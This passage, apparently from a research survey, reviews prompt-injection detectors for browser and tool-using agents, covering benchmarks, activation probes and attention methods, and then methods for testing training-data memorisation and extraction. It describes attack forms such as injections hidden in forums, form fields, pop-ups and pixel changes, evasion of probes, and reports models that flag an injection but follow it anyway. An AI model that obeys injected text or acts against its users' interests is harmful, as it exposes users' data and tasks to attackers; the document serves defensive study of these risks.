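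In the paper's tests, both the application's proper task and the injected one were ordinary language tasks such as summarising, correcting grammar or filtering spam. DataSentinel flagged at most 1% of clean texts for any task and missed at most 7% of existing attacks. Known-answer detection without the special training flagged up to 10% of clean texts and missed up to 21% of attacks optimised by computer. DataSentinel missed at most 6% of attacks designed to evade it, except when the proper and injected tasks were both sentiment analysis (judging whether a text is positive or negative), where it missed 87%. An attacker can bias such a judgement by choosing persuasive words, without giving the model a new task that would disrupt the check.

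DataSentinel did much worse on text from web pages. *WAInjectBench* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested it on 991 malicious passages and 2,707 harmless ones. It caught 98% of the explicit instructions hidden in web forms but none of the 84 planted in forum posts and issue reports, and its overall recall was 18.2%. The untrained version caught nothing. The best single detector, PromptArmor, which uses GPT-4o to judge the text, reached 27.7%. Two of DataSentinel's developers also worked on this benchmark, so the poor result is unlikely to reflect bias against the method.

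### BrowseSafe++ and its paired pages

If the attacked pages in a training set are mostly forum threads and the clean ones are mostly news articles, a detector can score well by telling the two kinds of page apart, without recognising a single injection. BrowseSafe++, the October 2026 benchmark that also supplies the starting injections for BrowseSafe-Adapt, addresses this problem with 38,675 pairs of pages, each consisting of an attacked page and an otherwise identical copy without the injection.

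Of these pairs, 32,187 use injections seen on live websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues started with pages that a deployed browser agent had read and that a classifier or one of 25 text patterns had marked as suspicious. They removed duplicates, had three language models each check every remaining page twice for an injection, and kept the page if at least four of the six checks found one. Another model then replaced real names, brands and other private details with invented ones, leaving the injection unchanged. The other 6,488 pairs use injections from an earlier benchmark, BrowseSafe.

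Chen and colleagues trained a small text detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on 29,500 of the pairs. It has 0.8 billion parameters, and training minimises this loss:

`loss = ½ [BCE(f(x⁺), 1) + BCE(f(x⁻), 0)] + λ × softplus(m − f(x⁺) + f(x⁻))`

Here *f* is the detector's score, *x*⁺ is the attacked page and *x*⁻ is its clean copy. The part in square brackets penalises wrong labels using binary cross-entropy (BCE), a standard measure of classification error. The last part trains the detector to score the attacked page higher than its copy by a margin *m*, and *λ* sets the weight of this part. Softplus is a smooth function that is close to zero once the gap between the two scores is well above *m*.

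With pairing, the detector can't improve by learning page style, because both copies have the same topic, layout and tone. If it raises its score for every forum page, that helps on the attacked copy but hurts on the clean one, and the gap between the two scores stays the same. Only the injection, or something that comes with it, can widen the gap. The published results don't include the same detector trained on unpaired pages, so they don't show how much of its performance comes from pairing.

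The test used the other 9,175 pairs. Browser agents read pages in different forms, so each detector received every page as HTML (its source code), as Markdown (plain text with simple formatting marks) and as an accessibility tree (the outline browsers provide for screen readers). F1 is out of 100, and FP is the false-positive rate in per cent.

| Detector | HTML, F1 / FP | Markdown, F1 / FP | Accessibility tree, F1 / FP |
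|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98.29 / 1.35 | 93.26 / 7.40 | 92.98 / 5.77 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 91.55 / 14.32 | 91.30 / 15.10 | 91.55 / 13.82 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.32 / 20.99 | 88.96 / 21.21 | 89.67 / 19.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 88.22 / 25.32 | 89.54 / 20.98 | 87.44 / 27.64 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 86.50 / 4.03 | 84.89 / 3.77 | 84.44 / 4.84 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 73.90 / 66.92 | 71.80 / 68.66 | 72.61 / 71.10 |
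| Llama 3.1 8B | 19.76 / 1.41 | 26.15 / 6.45 | 23.39 / 4.73 |

BrowseSafe-Guard had the best F1 score in every form. GPT-6 Astra came second but flagged about one clean page in seven. Claude Opus 5.5 raised far fewer false alarms than GPT-6 Astra, and fewer than BrowseSafe-Guard on Markdown and accessibility trees, but it missed more attacks. Claude Fable 5.1, which is not in the table, refused to classify 25–30% of pages. Screening 1,000 pages costs about $0.18 with BrowseSafe-Guard and between $18.95 and $180.61 with the frontier models.

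This comparison favours BrowseSafe-Guard, which was trained on tens of thousands of pages collected and checked in the same way as the test pages, while the general models got only a single written policy. PIGuard had a similar advantage on BIPIA but not elsewhere. Most of the paper's authors work at Perplexity, which makes an AI browser and has a commercial interest in showing that its small detector beats other companies' large models. The result is good evidence that a small specialised detector can outperform a frontier model on familiar kinds of page, but an independent test on other pages would be more informative.

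A detector finds different attacks depending on the form of the page it reads, even though every form contains the full injection. GPT-OSS, an open model from OpenAI, caught 73.7% of attacks using its best single form and 87.7% when a flag on any of the three forms counted as a detection. Under that rule, a false alarm on any one form also counts.

### Flagging an injection and then following it

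Chen and colleagues also gave 15 of the models an ordinary user task on the attacked pages. The models followed injections in 11,035 cases, and in 8,182 of these (74.15%) the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on 19.74% of pages, Claude Opus 5.5 on 15.83% and GPT-6 Astra on 1.59%.

These figures are much higher than the success rates for the same kind of unmodified injections in the BrowseSafe-Adapt test, where Sonnet 5 failed on only 2.1% of tasks. This is probably mainly because BrowseSafe-Adapt counted a failure only when the agent achieved the attacker's goal, whereas this test counted any movement towards the injected instruction, such as adopting a tone that only the injection requested. Even so, a model's ability to recognise an injection when asked is poor evidence that it will ignore one while working.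 A developer who wants to use that ability has to run the check as a separate step and act on the answer.

### When injections are rare

Half the pages in the BrowseSafe++ test contain an injection, but the share in ordinary browsing is surely far smaller. This difference matters when interpreting BrowseSafe-Guard's results on HTML, where the model was 98.30% accurate and passed 98.65% of clean pages. Because the test has equal numbers of attacked and clean pages, accuracy is the average of recall and the share of clean pages passed, so recall was about 98%.

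Suppose that one page in 10,000 contains an injection (nobody has published a reliable figure). A million pages would then include 100 with injections. The table shows what would happen if each detector's error rates on HTML stayed the same.

| Detector | Injections caught | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseSafe-Guard | 98 | 13,499 | 0.7% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, stricter threshold | 97 | 8,299 | 1.2% |
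| Claude Opus 5.5 | 80 | 40,296 | 0.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 97 | 143,186 | 0.07% |

With BrowseSafe-Guard at its normal threshold, a security team would review about 139 alarms for every real injection. For half the alarms to be real, the detector's false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.01%, or one clean page in 10,000. The benchmark has only 9,175 clean test pages, which is too few to confirm such a rate. Even if a detector raised no alarms on any of them, the result would only show, with 95% confidence, that its false-positive rate is below about 0.03%.

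The figures from the collection of BrowseSafe++ show the same problem in practice. After removing duplicates, Chen and colleagues had 1,092,957 suspicious pages, and a vote by three models confirmed only 58,036 of them (5.3%). The classifier had flagged about 603,000 pages, and sampling by text pattern supplied the rest. Even if every confirmed page had come from the classifier, the vote would have upheld only about one in ten of its flags. The vote can be wrong, and the 5.3% doesn't estimate how common injections are on the web, because the classifier and the text patterns had already selected the pages.

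The rejected pages would have made a useful test of false positives, because most were presumably harmless pages that looked like attacks. The clean half of BrowseSafe++ contains only copies of attacked pages with the injection removed, so BrowseSafe-Guard's false-positive rate on harmless pages that look suspicious could be much higher than 1.35%.

If the application blocks flagged pages automatically, users bear the consequences of false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 1.35%, an agent that reads 20 clean pages for a task has a 24% chance of having at least one blocked, assuming independent errors. When Chen and colleagues used BrowseSafe-Guard to screen Markdown pages for a Gemini agent, it blocked 6.93% of clean pages, and the agent's task completion rate fell from 97.85% to 91.21%. False alarms also accumulate when a page is divided into passages. *WAInjectBench* calculates that a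 combination of detectors with a false-positive rate of 2.48% per passage would flag 15.5% of clean pages if they averaged 6.7 passages each.

### Choosing a threshold

*Prompt Injection Detection is Regime-Dependent* (2026) also tests detectors at thresholds that allow few false positives, because a good AUROC doesn't guarantee a usable threshold. On HTML, BrowseSafe-Guard can use a stricter threshold with almost no loss of recall. On Markdown, lowering its false-positive rate from 7.40% to 0.88% reduces recall from about 94% to about 84%, so a developer who wants to block fewer clean pages will miss more attacks.

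A threshold that suits one detector may not suit another, even if the two have the same design. Shire and Kim trained one classifier five times, changing only the random starting point, and the threshold with the best F1 score ranged from 0.01 to 0.904. The format of the text can also change how often a detector flags it. PIGuard flagged 20.0% of the harmless outputs in one of Liu's AgentDojo tests, but 6.7% after Liu removed the field names and left the values. A developer should therefore set the threshold using recent text from the application, and check it again after changing the detector or the format.

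### Languages, screenshots and injections without a command

In 24.4% of BrowseSafe++ pairs, the injection and the page share no language, and most of these are English injections on pages in other languages. Pairing can't remove this clue, because the foreign passage appears only on the attacked page. A detector might learn to treat any sudden change of language as suspicious, and then flag harmless quotations. About nine in ten injections in the benchmark are in English and only 18 are in Hindi, so the overall scores are weak evidence about attacks in less common languages.

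Agents that work from screenshots need a detector that reads images. The image version of BrowseSafe-Guard had an F1 score of 93.32 and a false-positive rate of 6.08%. The best of four general models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, scored 78.70 and flagged 28.08% of clean screenshots, but Chen and colleagues did not test the largest models on this task. Images can expose attacks that text detectors miss. In *WAInjectBench*, GPT-4o caught 75% of screenshots with malicious pop-ups, while no text detector caught more than 1% of the pop-ups' text. However, GPT-4o caught none of the screenshots in which the attack consisted of tiny changes to the pixels.

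Injections that contain no explicit command are the hardest to recognise in text. For example, a misleading label on a form field can get an agent to enter private data without telling it to do anything. No text detector in *WAInjectBench* caught any form-field injections of this type. Rewriting the forum injections to remove explicit commands reduced PromptArmor's recall from 70% to 36%.

BrowseSafe++ contains few attacks of this kind. About 96% of its injections use explicit wording, partly because of how Chen and colleagues collected them. They included an injection from a live site only if the classifier or a text pattern had already flagged the page and the panel of models confirmed it. BrowseSafe-Guard's 98% recall therefore mostly measures how well it detects attacks that other detectors could already find.

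## Reading the model's internal state for signs of injection

A detector can examine the numbers a model computes while processing a passage, rather than the passage's wording. An injection that changes the model's answer must first change some of these numbers, so such a detector could in principle find the injection before the agent acts.

### Activations, attention and linear classifiers

A transformer processes text in a stack of layers. For each token it keeps a long list of numbers, known as the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. In the earliest layers the numbers mostly identify the token, and in the last layer they determine the probability of each possible next token. The values at each layer are the model's *activations*, or hidden states.

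Attention moves information between tokens through several heads in each layer. Each head assigns a weight to every token it can draw on, and these weights add up to 1. Tokens with higher weights contribute more information. At the end of an email assistant's prompt, for example, one head might put 0.8 of its weight on the user's request and 0.2 on the email.

An *activation probe* is a small classifier that reads activations, and has nothing to do with garak's probes, which are attack prompts. Most activation probes are linear:

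`z = w · h + b`

`p = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ᶻ)`

Here *h* is the list of activations, and *p* is the estimated probability that the text contains an injection. Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. For example, with two activations, 2 and −1, weights of 1.5 and 0.5, and *b* = −1, *z* is 1.5 and *p* is about 0.82. A real model has thousands of activations per token, but it computes them anyway, so a probe adds very little computation.

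A linear probe can only add up weighted activations, so if it separates injected text from harmless text, the activations must already differ in some simple way. That difference may come from something other than the injection.

### Five methods and what they measure

A detector that reads the model's internal state might show that an injection is present, that the model has recognised it, or that the injection is steering the answer. Gupta and Tembey (2026), in *Are You Reading the Right Thing?*, adapted five methods to the same prompts to compare them.

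*PIShield* (2025) detects whether a prompt contains an injected instruction, regardless of whether the model obeys it. It inserts instructions into clean text, labels each example by whether an instruction was inserted, and records the activations at the last token of each prompt, which can draw on everything before it. It then trains a linear classifier for each layer and keeps the layer that is most accurate on a held-out fifth of the examples. The paper concludes that models represent inputs with and without instructions differently, so PIShield may also flag a document that contains a legitimate instruction.

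*Attention Tracker* (2024) doesn't train a classifier. It uses what its developers call the distraction effect, in which an injection draws some heads' attention away from the original instruction. Gupta and Tembey found these heads by comparing 30 ordinary sentences with 30 simple injections, which gave 19 heads in one model and 12 in the other. At the last token of a prompt, the method computes this ratio for each of the chosen heads:

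`focus = A(task) ÷ (A(task) + A(content))`

*A*(task) is the attention weight on the trusted task, and *A*(content) is the weight on the outside text. The score is 1 minus the average focus. In the email example, that head's contribution is 0.2, and it would rise to 0.6 if an injection drew 0.6 of the weight to the email. The score is closer to measuring steering, because it tracks where the model gets information as it begins to answer. It is still indirect, because text that receives little attention can determine the answer, as the Sightline research noted.

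Role probes test whether the model treats outside text as if it came from someone with more authority. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) trains its probes on the same web text placed inside different chat-system tags, such as those for a user's message or a tool's output, so the examples differ only in their tags. The probes can then show whether the model represents text injected into a tool's output as, for instance, a user's message.

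Gupta and Tembey report that in 1,000 trials from this research, the attack success rate rose from 2% for the injections the probe rated least like user text to 70% for those it rated most like user text. Role probes therefore measure one way an injection may steer the answer. The version in the comparison differs slightly because it measures resemblance to the system prompt.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents exposure probes for agents that use tools over several steps. A linear probe estimates from the model's hidden state whether the latest tool output contained an injection. This also detects only whether an injection is present, since the label is the same whether or not the agent obeys. But the probe reads the hidden state just before the agent replies, after the model has processed the whole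 conversation.

Dong and colleagues trained their probes on eight combinations of application, attack and system prompt from AgentDojo and tested them on 16 combinations in which all three were new. Across eight models with 2 billion to 2.8 trillion parameters, the probes reached AUROCs of 0.934 to 0.979. These figures are somewhat inflated because the researchers used the same test data to choose each model's best layer.

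The Jacobian lens looks for recognition. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, introduced it as a general way to find words that a model is disposed to say but may never write. The method measures how a small change to a layer's activations would affect the last layer, at the same token and later ones, and averages this effect over 1,000 ordinary prompts. It then applies the average to the activations of interest:

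`lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(J × h))`

*J* is the table of average effects for the layer, norm rescales the result, *W* converts it into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The output is a list of words ranked by probability. In one of the paper's examples, the list showed that a Claude model had identified suspicious search results as a prompt injection. Gupta and Tembey add that the model's answer did not mention this.

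The lens finds only concepts that fit in a single token, and its results for roughly the first third of the layers are mostly unreadable. Because it outputs only words, Gupta and Tembey turned it into a detector by training a classifier on how strongly words such as "injection", "fake" and "fraud" appeared.

### Successful and failed attacks

Gupta and Tembey tested two open-weight models (anyone can download their weights), Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and Gemma-4-26B-A4B-it. They gave each model 2,000 attacks and 1,000 harmless prompts, all consisting of a trusted task followed by outside content. A language model judged every reply at least twice, and they counted an attack as successful only if the reply materially carried out the injected instructions. 800 attacks succeeded on Qwen and 569 on Gemma.

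The table gives each method's AUROC against the harmless prompts.

| Method | Qwen, all attacks | Qwen, successful | Qwen, failed | Gemma, all attacks | Gemma, successful | Gemma, failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention Tracker | 0.794 | 0.949 | 0.691 | 0.707 | 0.887 | 0.636 |
| Exposure probe | 0.836 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.683 | 0.855 | 0.615 |
| Role probe | 0.707 | 0.822 | 0.631 | 0.770 | 0.802 | 0.757 |
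| Jacobian lens | 0.811 | 0.753 | 0.850 | 0.711 | 0.519 | 0.788 |
| PIShield | 0.793 | 0.637 | 0.898 | 0.935 | 0.821 | 0.980 |

On Qwen, Attention Tracker and PIShield look equally good overall, but they detect different attacks. Attention Tracker scored much higher on successful attacks (0.949 to 0.637), while PIShield scored much higher on failed ones (0.898 to 0.691). Gupta and Tembey suggest that the model can easily recognise and therefore reject a blatant injection, while a subtler one produces a weaker sign of recognition but has more influence on the answer.

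The overall score hides this difference because it is a weighted average. On Qwen, 40% of attacks succeeded:

`overall AUROC = 0.4 × AUROC on successful attacks + 0.6 × AUROC on failed attacks`

If 10% of the attacks had succeeded and the separate scores for successful and failed attacks had stayed the same, PIShield would have led by 0.87 to 0.72. At 80%, Attention Tracker would have led by 0.90 to 0.69. The researchers partly determined the mix by replacing some failed attacks with strengthened versions that worked.

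Those replacements complicate the result on Gemma, where they make up 234 of the 569 successful attacks. Each contains an added passage that presents the injection as authoritative. None of the failed attacks has this passage, so a method could score the successful group higher because of the extra text. The extra text can explain much less of the result on Qwen, where only 53 of the 800 successful attacks are replacements. Gupta and Tembey acknowledge that differences in wording, length or type of attack may also contribute. They call for tests with matched attacks and for experiments that alter the internal signal to see whether the answer changes.

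The BASIS study trained separate probes to detect whether an injection was present and whether it succeeded. Across six models, the presence probe separated attacks from harmless prompts perfectly, but its AUROC for telling successful attacks from failed ones was only 0.707. A probe trained on the outcomes reached 0.953. Dong and colleagues had weaker results with this approach on Qwen3-8B, where probes trained on attack success reached 0.825–0.891, compared with 0.959–0.976 for probes trained on exposure to an injection.

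### Blocking and investigation

A system that blocks attacks most needs to catch the ones that would work, since missing an injection that the model doesn't follow does little immediate harm. Of the five detectors compared, Attention Tracker was the best at catching attacks that would work on both models. It also produces its score before the reply begins. The Jacobian lens detector uses up to 20 tokens of the reply, so it can't stop the reply from starting, but it could still delay a later action.

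Attention Tracker needs the full attention weights, which fast implementations of attention don't expose. The exposure probe avoids this problem and ranked second on both models at detecting successful attacks. Neither result justifies automatic blocking, because Gupta and Tembey set no thresholds and so did not measure how many harmless prompts a working detector would block.

Failed attacks also matter in an investigation because they can show that someone has planted an injection in a document. A security team can then check other material from the same source. PIShield's signal suits this work better. The Jacobian lens can help an analyst understand how the model interpreted a document, as long as the analyst treats the words it produces as clues. These roles also depend on the model. On Gemma, PIShield scored 0.821 on successful attacks, fairly close to Attention Tracker's 0.887.

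### Probes that learn the conversation

AgentDojo's injections appear at predictable moments and usually make a tool's output longer, so a probe can score well by learning the position and length of the text. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, tested this on six open models, training probes with Dong and colleagues' method. They compared the probes with a classifier that used no activations, only four numbers describing the position in the conversation and three giving text lengths. This classifier reached an AUROC of 0.91–0.98, close to the probes' 0.97–1.00. With position alone, it reached 0.80–0.86.

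They then tested the probes on cases where position could not help. For each attack, they made a *clean twin*, the same moment in a run of the same task without the injection. They also made a *look-alike*, which put a harmless notice in the attack's formatting, and a version with a harmless instruction meant for a human reader, such as a request to bring a laptop to a workshop. Another version presented the attacker's request as plain text, which the probe should still flag.

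To fix this, they added clean runs, look-alikes and plain-text attacks to the training data. The extra harmless examples are *matched negatives*, which share the attack's position or formatting but not its harmful request. The table shows the median share of cases flagged across the six models, first in applications the probe was trained on and then in new ones.

| Test case | Should the probe flag it? | Standard probe (%) | With matched negatives (%) |
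|---|---|---|---|
| Clean twin | No | 80 / 70 | 17 / 6 |
| Look-alike | No | 98 / 94 | 11 / 10 |
| Harmless instruction | No | 90 / 82 | 33 / 15 |
| Plain-text attack | Yes | 98 / 95 | 96 / 58 |

In familiar applications, the standard probes scored an attack above its clean twin 87% of the time. But at the default threshold, they would raise many false alarms. If 1% of tool outputs contained an attack, a standard probe would send about 315,000 of every million outputs for a second check, which would take 88 hours at one second per check. The improved probe would send about 74,000, which would take 21 hours.

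The new training data improved detection of successful attacks much less than it reduced false alarms. With thresholds that flagged 1% of normal outputs in the training applications, the standard probe caught 79% of successful attacks in familiar applications, and the improved probe caught 95%. Changing only the type of linear classifier, with the same training data, had already raised the standard probe's 79% to 91%. When Kale and Vishwanath instead set the threshold on a new application's own traffic, the standard probe caught 87% of successful attacks and the improved probe caught 74%. That threshold was already strict enough to exclude most clean twins.

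Dong and colleagues anticipated the concern about shortcuts. They point out that the gap between a probe's scores on training and held-out data shrinks with more training data. A probe trained on AgentDojo also scored 0.965 on a mixture of cases from two other benchmarks. This is good evidence against shortcuts found only in AgentDojo, but a transfer test cannot expose a shortcut that also exists in the new data. Clean twins address that problem directly, and a classifier with no access to the model shows how much of a score comes from position and length.

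### New datasets and prompt templates

An activation probe that does well on held-out examples from familiar datasets may not do as well on a new one. Gupta and Tembey cite work by Fomin in which probes learned to identify which dataset an example came from, and performed much worse on datasets left out of training. Repeating the test with each dataset left out in turn checks for this problem.

Attention Tracker avoids some of this risk by using synthetic sentences to choose its attention heads. However, *Attention-based Classification for Indirect Prompt Injection* (2026) notes that the original evidence for transfer came from single-exchange benchmarks, not agents. Gupta and Tembey's prompts also involve a single exchange, so their strong result for successful attacks does not show whether the transfer extends to agents.

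The prompt template matters because rearranging a prompt changes the model's activations and attention, even if the task and document stay the same. The exposure probes in Gupta and Tembey's test were trained on AgentDojo's long agent conversations, and their overall AUROC on single prompts was only 0.836 for Qwen and 0.683 for Gemma. Those two models were not among the eight that Dong and colleagues tested, so the template may not explain the whole drop.

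A probe can't tell attacks from harmless prompts by format when both use the same template, but testing it on that template doesn't show how it will perform on others. Kale and Vishwanath put harmless notices into two attack formats for which the training data had no harmless look-alikes. In familiar applications, the improved probe wrongly flagged 49% of these notices, compared with 11% in the format it had trained on. Kale and Vishwanath recommend training with harmless look-alikes in every format.

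An attacker who knows about a probe may be able to evade it. Dong and colleagues had a language model rewrite injections until they fooled the agent, and their probes still reached an AUROC of at least 0.992 on two models. However, the search rewarded attacks for fooling the agent, not the probe. Kale and Vishwanath cite research showing that an attacker can optimise an input so that the activations it produces look harmless.

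### When a model registers the danger and acts anyway

A model can act unsafely even when its internal state correctly signals an injection, just as some models in the BrowseSafe++ tests followed injections they had flagged. Dong and colleagues examined 634 turns in which Qwen3-8B had just read an injection and the probe had detected it. According to Gupta and Tembey, the model identified the risk in its written reasoning but took no defensive action in 47.0% of these turns. In another 30.9%, its reasoning did not discuss the risk.

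This is a reason not to treat a probe's score as proof of what the model will do, but it also makes the probe more useful, because the surrounding software can act on a signal that the model can't be relied on to act on itself. Dong and colleagues had the application insert a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning whenever the probe's score passed 0.5, and keep doing so for the next three turns. On difficult AgentDojo attacks, this reduced the success rate from 47.2% to 2.9% for Qwen3-8B and from 34.6% to 0% for Qwen3.5-27B.

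Adding the warning only when the probe triggered it also let the agent complete more harmless tasks than adding it on every turn. Qwen3.5-27B completed 92.4% of these tasks without the defence, 89.7% with warnings triggered by the probe and 82.4% with a warning on every turn. But a reminder attached to every tool output did almost as well for this model without access to activations, with a 0.1% attack success rate and 89.0% of tasks completed. The probe made a much larger difference for Qwen3-8B, where the reminder left the attack success rate at 18.2%.

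### Who can read the activations

All five methods need the model's internal states. A company that runs an open-weight model can record them, but a customer who rents a closed model normally cannot. The closed model's provider can, and could offer the detector as part of the service, though customers would then depend on the provider's tests.

Dong and colleagues ran conversations from other agents through Qwen3-8B and found that its exposure probe did about as well as each agent's own probe. A customer who cannot read a closed model's internal state could therefore use a small open model to check text before it reaches the closed one. This check can detect an injection, but because it measures the small model's reaction, it cannot show whether the injection is steering the closed model.

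A text classifier may be enough for some applications. Kale and Vishwanath trained a simple one, based on word frequencies, on their matched examples, and it distinguished attacks from their clean twins at least as well as the probe did. In new applications, with thresholds set on local traffic, the classifier caught 87% of successful attacks and the probe caught 74%. With thresholds carried over from the training applications, the classifier caught only 38% and the probe caught 82%. The probe was also better at detecting attacks in plain text.

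Some providers already use probes in their products. Dong and colleagues cite an OpenAI classifier that reads activations to detect requests about harmful topics. Kale and Vishwanath report that placing probes in front of larger classifiers has cut the cost of monitoring for other risks more than tenfold.

The clearest published figures on prompt injection come from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. Its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 says that many Anthropic products run "prompt injection probes", which inspect tool results before the model acts on them. Kale and Vishwanath cite these as an example of probes on hidden states, although the card describes them by what they inspect and flag. In Claude's auto mode, which lets an agent act without asking for approval each time, a probe that flags a tool output adds a warning to the agent's context instead of blocking the output,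 according to Anthropic.

Anthropic tested the probes with an automated attacker that had 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios. With extended thinking on, the probes reduced the share of successful attempts against Opus 5 from 0.56% to 0.18%, and the number of scenarios with at least one success from 13 to 4. They helped Claude Mythos 5 much less: the share of successful attempts fell from 0.45% to 0.41%, while the number of scenarios with a success rose from 8 to 11. The attacker had trained on earlier models and did not adapt to these two. The published results omit the share of harmless tool outputs that the probes flag, so readers cannot judge how much the probes would disrupt normal use.

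## Detecting training data and hidden context that a model can leak

Leaks from a model's weights and leaks from its context window need different tests. Usually only the developer can search the training data behind the weights, so an outside tester who sees a suspicious passage must first work out whether it came from training. The context window is easier to test because a tester can often read it, change it or plant something in it beforehand.

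### Memorisation, extraction and membership

Suppose a hospital fears that a model was trained on its patients' letters. Membership means that a particular letter was in the training set, memorisation means that the weights encode it, and extraction means getting the model to write it out. Extraction implies memorisation, and memorisation implies that the letter, or a near-copy, was in the training set. But models memorise only part of their training data and may never reproduce some of what they have memorised.

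*The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024) also separates extraction, in which a user sets out to obtain a copy, from regurgitation, in which the model outputs a copy whether or not the user wanted one. A test that searches hard for extractable text measures how much a determined person could get, which may be far more than ordinary users see.

Membership inference uses a model's behaviour to estimate whether a text was in its training set. A simple version calculates the probability the model assigns to the text and classifies it as training data if that probability is above a threshold. This can harm people even if the model never reproduces any of the text. For example, if a model was trained on patient letters from a hospital that treats only one illness, confirming that someone's letter was in the training set reveals their diagnosis.

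Membership inference is hard to do reliably because a model can assign fluent text a high probability whether or not it trained on it. Evaluation datasets can also contain clues that reveal membership without the model. *Learning to Detect Language Model Training Data via Active Reconstruction* (2026) cites research in which "blind" baselines, which never consult the model, beat membership inference attacks. For example, if the training texts are older than the other texts, a date in a text can reveal which group it belongs to. A long, exact reproduction is much harder to explain unless the model trained on the text, so extraction has become the usual evidence of memorisation.

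### The standard test and its probabilistic version

According to *Extracting books from production language models* (Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues, 2026), the most common extraction test starts with a 100-token passage of known training data. The tester prompts the model with the first 50 tokens (the prefix), and the model continues by choosing the most probable token at every step (greedy decoding). The test succeeds if the next 50 tokens exactly match the rest of the passage (the suffix). Researchers generally accept that 50 tokens, or about 38 words, is long enough to make a chance match extremely unlikely.

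Greedy decoding produces a single continuation, but most applications sample their tokens and can produce many. Probabilistic extraction therefore calculates the chance of sampling the exact suffix:

`p = P(y₁ | prefix) × P(y₂ | prefix, y₁) × … × P(y₅₀ | prefix, y₁ … y₄₉)`

Here *y*₁ to *y*₅₀ are the tokens of the true suffix. The tester can calculate *p* without sampling, by running the whole passage through the model once and multiplying the probabilities it gives these tokens. This requires access to the token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

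*Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (Cooper, Lemley and colleagues, 2026) describes a passage from *The Great Gatsby* for which the standard test fails to detect memorization by Llama 1 13B, an early open-weight model from Meta. The test fails because the greedy continuation differs slightly from the book. But the exact suffix has a probability of 0.1431, so the model would produce it about once in seven tries. The greedy continuation has a probability of 0.1477, and another near-copy has a probability of 0.0671. Adding the three gives a chance of at least 0.3579 that the model produces some near-verbatim copy.

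A full near-verbatim test would add up the probabilities of every suffix within a set number of edits, but there are far too many to compute. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, changing up to two tokens out of 50 gives more than a trillion versions. Sampling also takes a lot of computation, because a reliable estimate of a probability near one in 1,000 requires about 100,000 samples.

The paper's solution uses beam search, keeping only the 20 most probable partial continuations at each step. Adding up the probabilities of the finished continuations that are close enough to the true suffix gives a lower bound on the probability of generating a near-copy, since some of the dropped continuations might also have counted. This takes about as much compute as 20 samples. On Wikipedia passages, it raised the share counted as extractable from 1.42% to 2.57% for OLMo 2 32B, an open model with public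 training data. For some passages in the experiments, the exact suffix had no chance of appearing while a near-copy had a probability above 0.85, so an exact-match test would have classified them as safe.

### Comparing with text the model never saw

A high probability doesn't prove memorisation, because capable models can predict much text they have never seen. In *Extractable Memorization from First Principles*, Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) examined an earlier test that counts a sentence as memorised if a prompt shorter than the sentence can elicit it. The test's developers had found such a prompt for a famous line by the hockey player Wayne Gretzky. Using Llama 2 13B, Cooper and colleagues found one for the same line, and another for a remark that the basketball player Jalen Brunson made in 2026, long after the model's training ended. The test therefore can't show that the model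 memorised the Gretzky line, although the model may well have done so.

Predictable text can score high even if the model has not memorised it. To account for this, the tester collects controls, which are texts of the same kind and length that the model cannot have seen, and scores them in the same way as the text under test. The tester then uses the control scores to set a threshold and claims memorisation only for text that scores above it.

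Suppose a tester has 999 controls and will accept a false-positive rate of 1%. The threshold is then the tenth-highest control score. Adding the candidate text makes 1,000 scores, and if the candidate is just another text the model never saw, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places. To beat the tenth-highest control, it must take one of the top ten, and the chance of that is 10 in 1,000, or 1%. In general, for *N* controls and an accepted false-positive rate *α*, the threshold is the *K*th-highest control score, where:

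`K = α × (N + 1), rounded down`

If the tenth-highest control had a probability of 0.0004, a candidate at 0.002 would count as memorised, while one at 0.0003 would lead to no claim either way. With 999 controls, the lowest false-positive rate a tester can guarantee is 0.1%, and guaranteeing 0.01% would take 9,999. The rate applies to each text separately, so a tester who checks 10,000 unseen passages at 1% should expect about 100 false claims.

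Cooper and colleagues applied this to OLMo 2 32B with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 controls from entries dated after its training ended. With greedy decoding and 10-token suffixes, the model reproduced 7.54% of the training passages, but the false-positive rate on the controls was 1.84%. About 24% of the apparent extractions (1.84 out of 7.54) were therefore false positives, although the comparison doesn't show which ones. With 50-token suffixes, the model reproduced 0.74% of the training passages, and the false-positive rate was 0.04%. That rate came from one control that turned out to be in the training data.

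A test with a 50-token suffix finds more memorisation than one with a 10-token suffix when the scores are probabilities and both tests have the same false-positive rate. Without those conditions, the 10-token test seems to find ten times as much. At a false-positive rate of about 0.1%, a 10-token suffix needed a probability above 0.95 to count as memorised, because so many controls scored highly, while a 50-token suffix needed only about 0.000009. After subtracting the false-positive rate, the test found memorisation in 2.64% of passages with the 50-token suffix and 1.06% with the 10-token suffix.

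The guarantee depends on how closely the controls match the text under test. Controls that quote material from the training data raise the threshold, so the test misses real memorisation. The threshold falls if the controls are harder to predict than the candidates, which leads to false claims of memorisation. The Wikipedia controls all came from 2024, so they may contain names and events that made them somewhat harder to predict than the older entries. Sometimes no close match can exist. There can be no new Sherlock Holmes stories by Arthur Conan Doyle to use as controls, so a test of the old ones has to use other writers' mysteries, which weakens its conclusion.

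### Memorised text that never comes out

Testing a random sample of training data gives an average memorisation rate, which is a poor guide to how much of any one book or letter a model has memorised. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues measured memorisation of 200 books in *How much do open-weight LLMs memorize specific books?* and found that it varied enormously with the book and the model. In extreme cases, a model had memorised an entire book.

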